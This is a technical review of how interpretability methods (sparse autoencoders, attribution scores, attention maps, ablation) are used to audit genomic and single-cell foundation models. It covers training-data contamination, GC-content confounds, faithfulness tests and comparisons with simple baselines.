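Nucleotide Transformer, which is older than Evo 2, processes DNA in chunks of six letters. Its developers excluded viral genomes from the training data. In *Decode-gLM* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, University of Oxford researchers trained autoencoders on the model's activations from several layers and model sizes. They compared the resulting features with annotated sequences and found matches to more than 100 kinds of functional element.

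One of these was the CMV enhancer, from cytomegalovirus, a common human virus. An enhancer is a stretch of DNA that raises a gene's activity. According to the developers' description of the training data, the model should not have been trained on this sequence.

The match alone did not prove that the model had trained on viral sequence. The CMV enhancer works by attracting the human cell's own transcription factors, so it is full of binding sites that also occur in human DNA. A model trained only on cellular genomes could have learned those sites and responded to an unusually dense cluster of them. The Oxford researchers traced the signal to contamination in the reference databases, the public genome collections that supply training data. Viral sequence had entered the training set in records that the exclusion did not catch.

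Laboratory DNA is a likely source of the contamination. Biologists routinely use the CMV enhancer in plasmids, small rings of DNA that carry a gene into cells, and traces of a plasmid can end up in the published genome of any organism the laboratory sequences.

*Decode-gLM* also describes a second autoencoder, trained on the first one's decoder, that groups related features. One group covered several annotations from HIV. Such groups could help an auditor who has found one unexpected feature look for others like it.

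Filtering training data does not guarantee that a model lacks the capability the filter was meant to remove.

#### Why contamination matters in a clinic

A hospital or regulator usually has only the developer's description of the training data. Nucleotide Transformer shows that this description can be wrong even when the developer wrote it in good faith, because the error was in databases the whole field uses. Other models trained on the same records may have the same problem.

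Contamination can also invalidate a test. Suppose a laboratory builds a tool that recognises viral DNA in patients' samples and tests it on 200 viral sequences that are supposedly absent from the underlying model's training data, but 80 of them were included under other labels. The tool detects all 80 and 72 of the remaining 120. The laboratory reports a detection rate of 76%, but the rate for new viruses, and therefore for patients with unfamiliar infections, is 60%.

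Leakage in pretraining is usually less severe than leakage of labelled test cases, because the model is trained on the sequence but not the diagnosis. Even so, a model can do well on a sequence from its training data without having learned the underlying biology. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* raises this objection to Evo 2's tests of generated DNA, many of which may measure how well the model reproduces sequences similar to its training data.

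Contaminated references are already a problem for laboratories that use no language model. To diagnose an infection, some laboratories sequence all the DNA in a patient's sample and match the fragments to known genomes. If a viral record contains a stretch of human DNA, the patient's own DNA can match it and produce a false report of a virus. *Masking recurrent contaminants in reference sequences improves specificity of clinical metagenomic sequencing* describes a remedy, which is to cut every human chromosome into simulated fragments of 150 letters, align them with the viral database and mask the database regions that match.

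#### What an ordinary data check would have found

The same kind of alignment would very probably have caught the CMV enhancer. Its sequence is well known, and a developer who searched the training set for common viral and plasmid sequences would have found each copy, its exact position and the record that contained it. A feature supplies none of those details. LAMBDA ran such a check before building its benchmark, using the alignment program BLAST to remove known phage sequences from the bacterial data. It then grouped similar sequences and kept each group entirely within the training, validation or test set.

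Features can reveal contamination that no one thought to look for, which an alignment, like a probe, cannot do. An alignment also requires the training data, which many developers do not release, whereas an autoencoder needs only the model's weights and some DNA to run through the model.

The absence of a viral feature does not prove that the model's training data was clean. The autoencoder may have dropped a rare pattern, or its training sequences may never have activated that pattern. Where the model's training data is available, the alignment search should come first, and features can then suggest what else to search for.

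### What an untrained model rules out

A feature that matches an annotation does not by itself show that the model learned anything, because a network with random weights also turns different DNA into different activations. For example, if a motif contains TATAAA, a random network that processes six letters at a time gives that chunk distinctive activations, and an autoencoder might turn them into a feature that appears to detect the motif.

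The Oxford researchers tested whether the features came from pretraining by probing a randomly initialised version of the model, which had the same architecture but no training on DNA. They concluded that the features did come from pretraining, which rules out the architecture and the division into chunks as sufficient explanations on their own. The RumiFold study used a different control, an untrained dictionary, to test whether the labelling procedure would find matches by chance in a trained model's activations.

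An untrained control is necessary because untrained models can perform well. In LAMBDA's test of telling phage from bacterial DNA, a simple classifier on embeddings from an untrained Nucleotide Transformer scored 0.583, far above the chance level of 0. Pretraining raised the score to 0.951. Another model, GENERanno, scored 0.418 untrained and 0.979 pretrained. An auditor who saw only the pretrained scores would attribute too much of the performance to pretraining.

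The benefit of pretraining also varies by task. *Canonical self-supervised pretraining paradigm constrains the capacity of genomic language models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues) evaluated 11 DNA language models on gene regulation tasks and found limited advantages over a random baseline. LAMBDA attributes earlier results of this kind to benchmarks that were too easy to reveal the difference. But its own evidence comes from bacteria and phages, so it does not settle whether pretraining helps with human regulatory DNA, where many disease variants lie.

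Comparing a trained model with an untrained one cannot rule out every misleading feature. If the model learned a misleading pattern in pretraining, the feature for that pattern will be absent from the untrained version, just as a genuine feature would be.

### Separating motifs from base composition

GC content, the share of letters in a stretch of DNA that are G or C, varies widely along the genome and is a common source of such misleading patterns. Suppose a transcription factor binds to GGGCGG. In random DNA with a GC content of 40%, each G or C has a probability of 0.2, so the motif begins at a given position with a probability of 0.2⁶, or about 1 in 16,000. At a GC content of 70%, the probability is 0.35⁶, or about 1 in 540. A feature that only tracks GC content will fire around this motif far more often than chance, and researchers may name it after the factor.

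Ali (2026), in *Causal dictionary learning reveals and validates transcription-factor binding features*, found that GC content and repetitive DNA produced hundreds of spurious transcription-factor features. The study trained Top-K autoencoders on two DNA models, Nucleotide Transformer and DNABERT-2, and compared the features with position weight matrices, which record how often each letter occurs at each position of a factor's known sites. In LAMBDA, the same two model families were the most sensitive to GC content. When the researchers shuffled each sequence, which destroys its meaning but preserves its composition, the models' scores ranged from 0 to 0.13, and these two families scored highest.

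Ali's remedy has two stages. The first compares DNA that a factor binds with DNA of matching composition, so that a feature can no longer succeed by tracking GC content. In the second, an ablation, he removed one feature's direction from the activations while the model was running and measured how much the model's predicted probabilities for the DNA letters changed.

He tested 15 features for each of three transcription factors in each of the two models. After the composition controls, between 7 and 14 of the 15 passed, depending on the factor and model, so as many as 8 failed. To check that the procedure would not pass just anything, he repeated it with scrambled binding labels and with randomly chosen features. Neither produced a detectable signal.

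*Hidden State Genomics* gives another reason for the second stage. The researchers trained autoencoders on all 24 layers of a version of Nucleotide Transformer and labelled the features by correlation with known regulatory regions. The labels were inconsistent from layer to layer and could not support claims about what caused a prediction. When the researchers intervened on features linked to where the cancer drug cisplatin binds to DNA, some features could eliminate the predictive signal on their own, while others shifted it only in combination. Ranking features by correlation would not reveal that difference.

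Ali's strongest claim is that the validated features represent binding in particular cell types and not just the presence of a motif. That claim has limits, because nearly all of a person's cells contain the same DNA and neither model receives any information about the cell. A feature can mark sites whose surrounding sequence resembles that of sites bound in, say, blood cells, but it cannot show whether the factor is bound in a given cell. Determining this for a patient's variant would require a laboratory measurement or a model trained on such measurements.

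## Transcription-factor binding: testing whether explanations are right

Nobody knows the correct explanation for most of a DNA model's predictions, but transcription-factor binding is an exception. The model receives a stretch of DNA, often 512 letters, and predicts whether a particular protein binds to it. Laboratory experiments supply the yes-or-no labels, and databases such as UniBind also record where in the stretch the protein's motif lies. An auditor can therefore run an attribution method and check whether the highest-scoring letters fall on the motif.

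A mismatch may mean that the method's description of the model is wrong, or that the model reached its answer without using the motif.

### Five ways to score a letter

A toy model makes the methods easier to compare. It has two inputs, a and b, each equal to 1 if its copy of the motif is present and 0 if not, and it predicts binding as min(1, a + b). One copy is enough for the full score of 1, and the example sequence has both.

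In-silico mutagenesis changes one letter at a time and reruns the model. For position i and new letter c, the effect is

Δ(i, c) = f(x with c at position i) − f(x)

where x is the sequence and f(x) the prediction. A sequence of 512 letters needs 3 × 512 = 1,536 reruns. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, point out that this approach can miss redundant signals. In the invented model, deleting either copy leaves the prediction at 1, so both copies score 0.

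Integrated Gradients starts from a neutral baseline x′ and moves in a straight line to the real input. Along the way it adds up the gradient, the rate at which the prediction responds to each input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define the score of input i as

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. With a baseline of no motifs, the invented prediction rises over the first half of the path and then stays flat, so each copy scores 0.5. The scores always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

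Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT also divides up the difference between the prediction and its value on a reference input. It passes credit backwards through the network one layer at a time. At a unit with input h and output y, its basic rule multiplies the credit by Δy/Δh, where Δ is the difference from the reference. In the invented model, a + b rises from 0 to 2 while the prediction rises from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is ½ and each copy again scores 0.5. The user has to choose the reference. A black picture is an obvious choice for images, but DNA has no obvious equivalent, so Shrikumar and colleagues used either average letter frequencies or several shuffled copies of the sequence.

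LIME masks random sets of positions and fits a simple linear model to the results. It chooses the scores φ that minimise

Σ w(z) [f(z) − (φ₀ + Σᵢ φᵢzᵢ)]²

where zᵢ is 1 if a masked copy z keeps position i and 0 if not, and the weight w(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. The invented model has four possible copies, with predictions of 0, 1, 1 and 1. If all four count equally, the best-fitting line gives each motif a score of 0.5.

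The Categorical Jacobian measures how changing the letter at one position shifts the model's predicted letter probabilities at every other position, without using the binding prediction. This produces a table of couplings between pairs of positions, and averaging the absolute couplings of position i gives that position a single score.

### The Exeter audit

Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), of the University of Exeter, compared all five methods in *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a position paper at the ICML conference. They fine-tuned three models, DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and the third version of Nucleotide Transformer, on about 289,000 sequences and held out chromosome 9 for testing. They used five transcription factors as test cases, choosing CTCF and MAX as easy cases, SP1 and TBP to reveal whether a method merely tracks GC-rich or AT-rich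 DNA, and GATA1 to test precision on a short motif. More than 88,000 sequences had annotated motifs, counting both the training data and chromosome 9.

Nucleotide Transformer was the most accurate model, with accuracy ranging from 85% on TBP to 95% on CTCF. DNABERT-2 was only 59% accurate on MAX, so an explanation of its MAX predictions describes a model that had learned little about MAX binding.

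Zhou and colleagues first tested whether the methods agree. They ranked the positions in each sequence by the absolute value of their scores and calculated Spearman correlations between methods, which are 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was below 0.4 for every pair of methods. In-silico mutagenesis and LIME agreed most, averaging 0.373, while Integrated Gradients and the Categorical Jacobian averaged −0.021.

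These correlations make the methods' agreement look worse than it is, because most of the 512 positions lie outside the motif and their order may be noise. If two methods both put the 19 letters of a CTCF motif at the top but order the other 493 at random, their expected correlation is only about 0.11. The audit's other measure avoids this problem by comparing each method's top 20 positions, dividing the number on both lists by the number on at least one. The best pair, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, scored 0.494. Two lists that share 13 positions score 13/27, or 0.48, so these methods typically shared about 13 of their 20. That is more than half, although Zhou and colleagues describe the score as agreement on fewer than half of the most important positions. Two lists chosen at random would score about 0.02.

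The second test measured faithfulness in two ways. In the deletion test, the researchers masked positions with the neutral letter N, starting with the highest-scored, and tracked the predicted probability. If the scores are faithful, the probability should fall quickly and the area under its curve should be small. The insertion test started from a fully masked sequence and restored the highest-scored positions first, so a large area suggests faithful scores.

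For CTCF on Nucleotide Transformer, masking the letters that in-silico mutagenesis marked as important made the prediction fall fastest, while masking those marked by DeepLIFT and the Categorical Jacobian made it fall slowest. Integrated Gradients had the smallest deletion area for most factors, with wide variation between sequences. For SP1 and TBP, every method's deletion area was close to 1, meaning that masking the supposedly important letters barely changed the prediction.

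#### Overlap with the true site

The third test compared the explanations with annotated motifs. For a motif of length L, the researchers found the run of L letters with the highest total score and calculated the share of it that overlapped the motif.

Suppose a 19-letter CTCF motif occupies positions 247 to 265, and the highest-scoring run occupies positions 252 to 270. They share the 14 letters from 252 to 265, so the overlap score is 14/19 = 0.74.

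On Nucleotide Transformer, every method's median score for CTCF exceeded 0.5. Median scores for MAX and GATA1 were mostly between 0.2 and 0.4, though the Categorical Jacobian's was near zero on GATA1. For SP1 and TBP, most sequences scored close to zero with every method. Zhou and colleagues suggest that background composition confounded those explanations.

### Did the methods fail, or did the models ignore the motif?

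Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, object that an overlap score means little without its chance level. For a motif of length L in a window of N letters, a randomly placed run achieves an average overlap of

π = L / (N − L + 1)

For CTCF, the chance level π is 19/494, or 0.038. The corrected score is (s − π)/(1 − π), where s is the original score. It is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect overlap. The example score of 0.74 becomes 0.73. Chance levels varied 3.6-fold across 268 transcription factors, purely because motifs differ in length.

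Han and Kim claim that this correction overturns the audit's grouping of the five factors because GATA1 moves up to second place. But GATA1 was already second in their own figures before correction, so they give the correction too much credit. Average overlap was then 0.586 for CTCF, 0.502 for GATA1, 0.339 for MAX, 0.013 for TBP and 0.009 for SP1. The preprint is also inconsistent about whether these values come from its own models or from the audit's published plots.

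Their other experiments matter more for interpreting the audit. Han and Kim fine-tuned HyenaDNA and DNABERT-2 on the same factors and tested whether the task required the motif. A simple classifier that used only short letter combinations came within 0.1 of the full model's AUROC for SP1 and TBP, but fell 0.32 short for CTCF. When they gave the TBP model random letters, its average score was 0.983, higher than the 0.745 it gave to sequences that TBP really binds. SP1 showed the same pattern. A model that scores random letters as binding sites is evidently not relying on the motif, so a faithful explanation of it should not highlight the motif.

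The near-zero overlap for SP1 and TBP may therefore correctly reflect that the models learned a shortcut, which would be useful for an auditor to know. Validation performance would not have revealed such a shortcut, because HyenaDNA's AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.97 for all five factors. GC content alone does not explain it either, since a classifier that used only GC content barely beat chance.

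A single training run is also a weak basis for comparing factors. In Han and Kim's first three runs, the corrected overlap for GATA1 was about 0.49 each time. In two more runs it fell to 0.32 and 0.27, although the model's AUROC hardly changed.

### Is masking a fair test?

In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues raised the main problem with deletion tests, which is that a prediction may fall because masking makes the input unlike the training data, not because the masked parts mattered. They found no empirical test that could separate the effects of unnatural inputs from those of a faulty model or a faulty explanation method, so they turned to axioms.

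Masking can fail badly as a test of explanations, as Han and Kim's CTCF model shows. The model still predicted binding, with a score of 0.596, when the window was all N and contained no evidence. Masking the 32 highest-scored letters lowered the prediction from 0.676 to 0.555, but masking 128 raised it to 0.767. Masking 32 random letters lowered it to 0.401, further than masking the 32 highest-scored ones. The area under such a deletion curve doesn't measure faithfulness. The MAX model scored a fully masked window at 0.032, so its prediction could fall as letters were masked.

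The effect of masking also depends on how a model divides up the sequence. HyenaDNA reads single letters, but DNABERT-2 groups them into multi-letter chunks from a vocabulary of 4,096, according to *DNA Language Models* (2026). Replacing a letter in the middle of a chunk with N breaks up the chunk. Han and Kim found that a 512-letter window took about 112 chunks before masking and 186 after 50 letters had become N. A deletion test on DNABERT-2 therefore removes evidence and also changes how the model divides up the sequence.

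*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds this concern into its definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful only for a stated set of changes to the input. Its scores must predict how those changes affect the output, and the model's training must have included such changes. Han and Kim replaced the motif with a different sequence of the same letter composition, did the same to an unrelated stretch of equal length, and compared the two drops in the prediction. Their ablation comes closer to this standard than replacing the motif with Ns, because the altered sequence still consists of ordinary DNA letters.

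### Should the methods agree?

The five methods measure different things, so they can disagree even when each is correct. Sundararajan and colleagues show two methods differing on the function min(x₁, x₂), with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ alone sets the value along the whole path from the baseline to the inputs. Shapley values, which average an input's effect over every order of adding the inputs, split the credit equally. Setting either input to zero, as a mutation test would, removes the whole output, so each input scores 1.

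Mathematical guarantees don't determine which attribution method's answer to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that every proof singling out Integrated Gradients assumes a particular class of methods and a particular path.

In genetic testing, the question is usually what happens if one letter changes, and in-silico mutagenesis measures the model's response to that directly. Its weakness with redundant motifs matters less here, because if a second copy of a motif keeps the prediction at 1, the model does predict that the variant has no effect. A developer who wants to know which parts of a sequence support a prediction needs a method that shares credit between the copies. Disagreement between DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients is more worrying, because both divide up the difference between the model's outputs for the sequence and for a reference. Their top positions matched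 better than those of any other pair in the audit.

### The survey and the seven guidelines

Zhou and colleagues also surveyed 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025 whose abstracts mentioned machine learning, interpretability, and genomics or related biology. They found that 86% used a single method and nearly half judged the explanations by eye. Most reported one to three successful examples and no failures. Only 2.81%, or about 100 papers, tested an explanation in the laboratory.

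A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted these data from the full texts. One of the researchers checked 100 randomly chosen papers and agreed with 98% of its entries. This check strongly supports the 86% figure but gives weaker support to the 2.81%. A random sample of 100 would contain only about three papers with laboratory tests, and the researcher disagreed with the model on the type of validation 4% of the time, which is more than the 2.81% being estimated. The search terms were also broad enough to include work on proteins and gene expression, so the percentages don't describe DNA models alone.

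In response, Zhou and colleagues propose seven guidelines, grouped by effort. They regard the first four as mandatory for any study that reports explanations.

| Effort | Guideline | What researchers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Low | G1 | Apply at least three methods of different types and report their agreement |
| Low | G2 | Compare the scores with random scores, and consider shuffled sequences |
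| Low | G3 | Set numerical criteria before examining the explanations |
| Low | G4 | Report results for all test samples and say how they chose any examples |
| Moderate | G5 | Mask or keep only the top positions and compare the effect with random masking |
| Moderate | G6 | Repeat the tests across confidence levels, sequence contexts and functional regions |
| High | G7 | Sample laboratory targets across the range of scores, register them in advance, include controls and report failures |

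Han and Kim point out that the audit itself did not follow G2, because it reported overlap scores without a random baseline. They would also check the model's prediction on a fully masked input and test whether the task can be solved without the order of the letters. Both checks are quick and would have helped with SP1, TBP and CTCF.

G1 is the most debatable because, under the proposed workflow, researchers stop if methods strongly disagree. This could discard a correct explanation because a method with a different purpose gave another answer. Researchers could instead choose a method by testing it. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* compared layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network as DeepLIFT does, with alternatives including Integrated Gradients, a summary of attention weights and random scores. Layer-wise relevance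 propagation became the study's main method because it was the most faithful on every architecture tested.

Zhou and colleagues consider several defences of current practice. The SP1 and TBP results contradict the first, that accurate models must have learned real biology. Another is that biologists can judge whether an explanation looks right, but people notice the examples they expected, and an explanation can match biology by coincidence without reflecting the model. There are also general benchmarks for attribution methods, but success at finding an object in a photograph is weak evidence that a method can find a 10-letter motif in a long sequence.

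Laboratory validation is the strongest alternative because only it tests whether a proposed mechanism operates in a cell. Zhou and colleagues agree, but note that researchers can test only a few predictions and tend to pick the most confident ones. The case for reporting failures and controls is convincing, but the audit provides weaker evidence that attribution methods themselves fail, because a low overlap score could also mean that the model did not use the motif.

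### An experimental bias found and removed

In one recent case, attribution exposed a fault that researchers then corrected. McAnany, Weilert and colleagues (2026), in *Positional interpretation of cis-regulatory code and nucleosome organization with deep learning models*, used MNase-seq, which maps nucleosomes, the protein spools around which cells wrap their DNA. An enzyme digests the exposed DNA and leaves the wrapped fragments, whose ends show where each nucleosome lay. But the enzyme cuts more readily at sequences rich in A and T, so the ends partly reflect this bias. McAnany explained in a Stowers Institute press release (2026) that the model predicted the data well partly because it had learned how the experiment was done.

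Their models are small networks trained on particular experiments, not foundation models, and predict a signal at every position instead of a single yes or no. Their method, PISA (pairwise influence by sequence attribution), runs a variant of DeepLIFT separately for each output position j to score the influence P(i→j) of each letter i on the signal there. Conventional attribution gives each letter one total, so positive and negative effects can cancel. In a model of fruit-fly DNA, for example, a repeat of the letters C and A lowered the signal at its centre and raised it on both sides, and its conventional score at that site was close to zero.

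On a plot of the PISA scores for MNase-seq, the enzyme's preference appeared as a narrow diagonal band, because it affects only cuts close by. The researchers separated it from biology by training the model to predict the two ends of each fragment separately. A letter that helps to position a nucleosome should influence both ends equally, while one that attracts the enzyme should influence only the nearer end. For a letter near one end,

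bias = P(i→near end) − P(i→far end)

If a letter scores 0.9 for the near end and 0.2 for the far end, the difference of 0.7 is bias and the remaining 0.2 is biology. McAnany and colleagues added up the bias scores to reconstruct the enzyme's contribution along the yeast genome and trained one model on that reconstruction alone. They then froze this model and trained a second one to account for the rest of the data.

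The correction removed the large spikes that marked the bias and left less bias than two existing correction methods. The uncorrected model had learned so many enzyme preferences that real motifs were hard to pick out, whereas the corrected model learned recognisable motifs already known to affect nucleosomes.

The team also used the corrected model to design three altered yeast strains. In two, the nucleosome moved as predicted, but for the third, the model wrongly predicted a stable nucleosome at the same position. The press release says only that the predictions worked.

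Researchers already knew about the enzyme's bias, and *Controls of Nucleosome Positioning in the Human Genome* had corrected for it using the letters at fragment ends. PISA showed how much of the bias a model had learned and provided a way to remove it. Both depended on knowing that the enzyme acts locally and that every fragment has two ends. A yes-or-no classifier has no output positions to compare, and a confounder such as overnight storage of blood samples would not appear as a diagonal band.

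## Single-cell models: attention maps against simple baselines

Researchers have tried to infer which genes control others from the internals of single-cell models. They can check the inferred links against experiments that reduce one gene's activity and record which other genes change, much as they checked DNA models against annotated motifs.

### How a cell becomes model input

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA copies of each gene in individual cells and produces a table with one row per cell and one column per gene. Most entries are zero, partly because many genes are off in a given cell and partly because the method misses many RNA molecules.

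Geneformer divides each gene's count by a typical value for that gene, then lists the genes from highest to lowest ratio. Suppose a cell has 50 copies of gene A, 8 of B and 3 of C, and typical counts are 100, 4 and 1. The ratios are 0.5, 2 and 3, so the model receives the list C, B, A. If C doubled to 6 copies, the list would stay the same. scGPT, another widely used model, receives each gene's name with its binned expression value, so its input could reflect the change.

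Geneformer learns by predicting which gene belongs at a hidden place in the list, and scGPT learns by predicting hidden expression values. Neither task requires knowledge of causes. If gene A switches on both B and C, then B predicts C well, even though blocking B would leave C unchanged.

### Reading a network from attention

Attention combines information from different genes by computing, for each gene i, a weight for every gene j in the cell:

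αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ/√d)

Here qᵢ and kⱼ are lists of d numbers computed from the activations of the two genes, and the sum runs over all genes m in the cell. The weights for gene i add up to 1. The model uses these weights to average a third list, the value, across all genes, and adds the result to gene i's activations.

Each attention head produces one table of weights per cell. The 316-million-parameter version of Geneformer has 18 layers with 18 heads each, so it produces 324 tables per cell. Researchers average these tables over many cells and treat a high weight between a transcription factor and another gene as a sign that the transcription factor regulates that gene. The developers of both Geneformer and scGPT presented this as an important use of their models.

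A high attention weight can have other explanations. The value it multiplies may be close to zero, or the result may have little effect on later layers. Earlier layers have also mixed information between genes, so the activations at gene j's position no longer describe gene j alone. And because training rewards anything that helps predict missing values, a head may simply link genes whose expression rises and falls together.

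### Attention against the variance of a gene

Ihor Kendiukhov tested these networks in a February 2026 preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, which reports 37 analyses and 153 statistical tests. The main data came from K562, a leukaemia cell line in which other researchers had turned genes down one at a time with CRISPR interference. For each of 280 knockdowns, he ranked the other genes by their attention link to the target gene and calculated an AUROC to measure how well the ranking picked out the genes whose expression changed.

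He compared attention with two simpler approaches. One used the correlation between the two genes' expression. The other used each candidate gene's mean expression, variance and frequency of zero counts. These single-gene baselines scored between 0.81 and 0.88 in K562, compared with 0.70 for attention. He repeated the comparison on RPE1, a retinal cell line.

| Predictor of which genes change | AUROC in K562 | AUROC in RPE1 |
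|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the knocked-down gene | 0.703 | 0.658 |
| Geneformer attention | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Variance of the candidate gene | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| All three single-gene properties | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| All three plus attention | 0.895 | 0.942 |

The variance baseline gives the same ranking whichever gene the experimenter turns down. It succeeds because some genes respond to almost any disturbance, and statistical tests detect changes more easily in some genes than in others. An AUROC of 0.70 for attention therefore can't show that the model has learned what a particular gene regulates.

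Because general responsiveness accounts for so much of the result, specific knowledge is also hard to detect with this test. Kendiukhov addressed this by comparing genes that changed with genes that did not, matched on all three properties. Attention then scored 0.609 in K562 and 0.568 in RPE1, but still added nothing to a classifier that had the single-gene properties. The K562 results are hard to reconcile, because a score of 0.609 should have improved the classifier if the matching had removed all differences in those properties. Some differences probably remained.

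The preprint's title attributes the attention signal to co-expression, but the results point more towards the expression properties of single genes. Adjusting for those properties removed about 76% of attention's above-chance agreement with TRRUST, a curated database of transcription factors and their targets. A separate adjustment for how similarly two genes are expressed removed only 3% of the agreement at layer 15. Attention is also not interchangeable with correlation, since it scored lower (0.55 against 0.65) when experimenters turned K562 genes up instead of down.

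Averages may hide some real regulatory links, since seven of 18 transcription factors had attention links that matched their known targets reliably better than chance. Kendiukhov also acknowledges that he had no positive control, meaning a case in which the same procedure recovers known causal regulation from realistic data.

### Removing the heads that match known regulation

An attention head that matches known gene regulation may still play no part in a prediction. Ablation can test this by setting the head's output to zero. Activation patching instead replaces the output with its value from another run. For example, a researcher runs the model on a normal cell and on one with a gene turned down, copies one head's output from the first run into the second, and measures how far the prediction moves back towards normal. The copied value comes from a real cell, so it is less likely than a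 zero to disrupt the model just because it is unusual.

Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 attention heads by their agreement with TRRUST. Ablating the top 5, 10, 20 or 50 left the AUROC for predicting changed genes between 0.701 and 0.704, not significantly below the baseline of 0.704. Ablating 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but statistically significant drop. He concluded that the apparently regulatory heads matter less than random ones.

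Kendiukhov checked that the ablation had disturbed the model, because one that barely did so would also produce no drop. Removing the top heads changed the model's output scores 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads. This rules out an ineffective ablation and suggests that Geneformer's own predictions depend on those heads.

The AUROC in this test measures how well attention weights rank genes, not those predictions. The baseline of 0.704 equals the score Kendiukhov reports for attention at layer 13. If the ablation test read its weights from that layer, removing heads from later layers couldn't affect the result, because the model computes its layers in order. This would explain why removing all 18 heads in layer 14 left the AUROC at exactly the baseline. It would also explain why removing random heads had a larger effect, since the heads that best match TRRUST are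 concentrated in late layers and a random selection includes early heads that feed into layer 13. A more informative test would compare Geneformer's predictions of a knockdown's effects with and without the heads.

#### When effects don't add up

Even an ablation with the right outcome measure can miss an important head if another head carries the same signal, just as deleting one of two redundant motifs can leave a prediction unchanged. Kendiukhov measures the gap between joint and separate effects as

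R = TE − Σ mᵢ

where TE is the effect of intervening on all the components together and mᵢ is the effect of component i alone. To allow for noise, he then calculates a lower bound,

A = max(0, |R| − 1.96 × SE(R))

where SE(R) is the standard error of R. Suppose removing two heads together lowers a score by 0.10, but removing either one lowers it by only 0.01. R is 0.08. With a standard error of 0.01, A is about 0.06, or 60% of the total effect.

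In archived patching results from immune, kidney and lung tissue, A was above zero in 10 of 16 comparisons, and the median ratio of A to the total effect was 0.725. Rankings of components by their separate effects may therefore be wrong, and a component with no effect alone may still matter in combination with others. Removing 50 heads at once reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because components outside those 50 may compensate for the loss.

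### The feature atlas and the circuit map

Researchers can look for regulatory knowledge in a model's activations as well as its attention maps. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, applied sparse autoencoders to the activations of every layer in both models, which yielded 82,525 features for Geneformer and 24,527 for scGPT. Depending on the model and layer, 29 to 59% of features matched at least one entry in five databases of pathways, protein interactions and gene regulation.

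Some of these features affect related outputs. Kendiukhov removed 50 well-annotated Geneformer features one at a time. The change at genes that fit the removed feature's annotation was a median of 2.36 times the change at other genes. The same test on scGPT gave a ratio of 0.98, but he no longer had the original expression values and had set every gene to 1, so this result is weak evidence about scGPT.

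He then looked for regulation by running Geneformer on cells in which experimenters had turned down one of 100 genes. In 92 cases, at least one feature changed. But for only 3 of 48 transcription factors did the changed features match the factor's known targets. With an autoencoder trained on more tissues, the number rose to 5, none of which were among the original 3. This lack of overlap suggests that some or all of the matches are due to chance.

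The evidence doesn't establish Kendiukhov's conclusion that the model, rather than the autoencoder, is the limiting factor. Geneformer may lack information about gene regulation, or this test may have been too weak to detect it. Each knockdown was represented by only 20 cells and changed an average of 2.5 features, TRRUST lists only a fraction of real targets, and the autoencoders left about 18% of the variation in Geneformer's activations unexplained.

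In the preprint *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Kendiukhov (2026) traced how features influence each other by removing features at one layer and recording which later features changed. This produced 96,892 links across four experiments. In the main experiment, about 53% of links between annotated Geneformer features connected two features that shared a biological label. But some features have many labels (one pair shared 142), so unrelated features may often share a label too. The 53% needs to be compared with the rate for random pairs.

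That work traced only well-annotated features. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) removed each of the 4,065 active features at layer 5 of Geneformer and found 1,393,850 links, though with only 20 cells per feature instead of 200. Eight of the 20 most connected features had no annotation, so an auditor who examined only annotated features would miss them.

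The redundancy in the title refers to features that Kendiukhov removed together. Removing two features from the same pathway had on average 74% of the sum of their separate effects, and removing three had 59%. If the features backed each other up, like the two heads in the example, removing them together would have an effect larger than the sum. The result is more consistent with features that each contribute to the same outputs and are each needed.

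The percentages may also reflect how he measured the effects. The map uses Cohen's d, which divides the average change by its spread. If two equal and unrelated changes add up, the average doubles while the spread grows by a factor of √2, so the combined d is only 71% of the sum of the two separate values. For three changes it is 58%. If Kendiukhov measured the joint removals this way, using the spread of changes between cells, most of the apparent redundancy could come from this calculation.

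These are all preprints by one author. They share data and code and cite each other, so they don't independently confirm one another. They also contain some errors. For example, the circuit map reports 27 times as many links as an earlier trace of 30 features, but that earlier count covered 120 features in four layers.

### Do the models predict better than simple methods?

Other studies have tested the models' performance rather than examining their internals. *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models* (Kedzierska et al., 2025) compared embeddings from Geneformer and scGPT, without fine-tuning, with two established programs for single-cell data, Harmony and scVI, and with simply keeping the most variable genes. On most datasets, the foundation models were worse at separating known cell types. *GenePT* (Chen and Zou, 2023) used ChatGPT's embeddings of written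 gene descriptions in place of expression data and matched or exceeded Geneformer and scGPT on many tasks.

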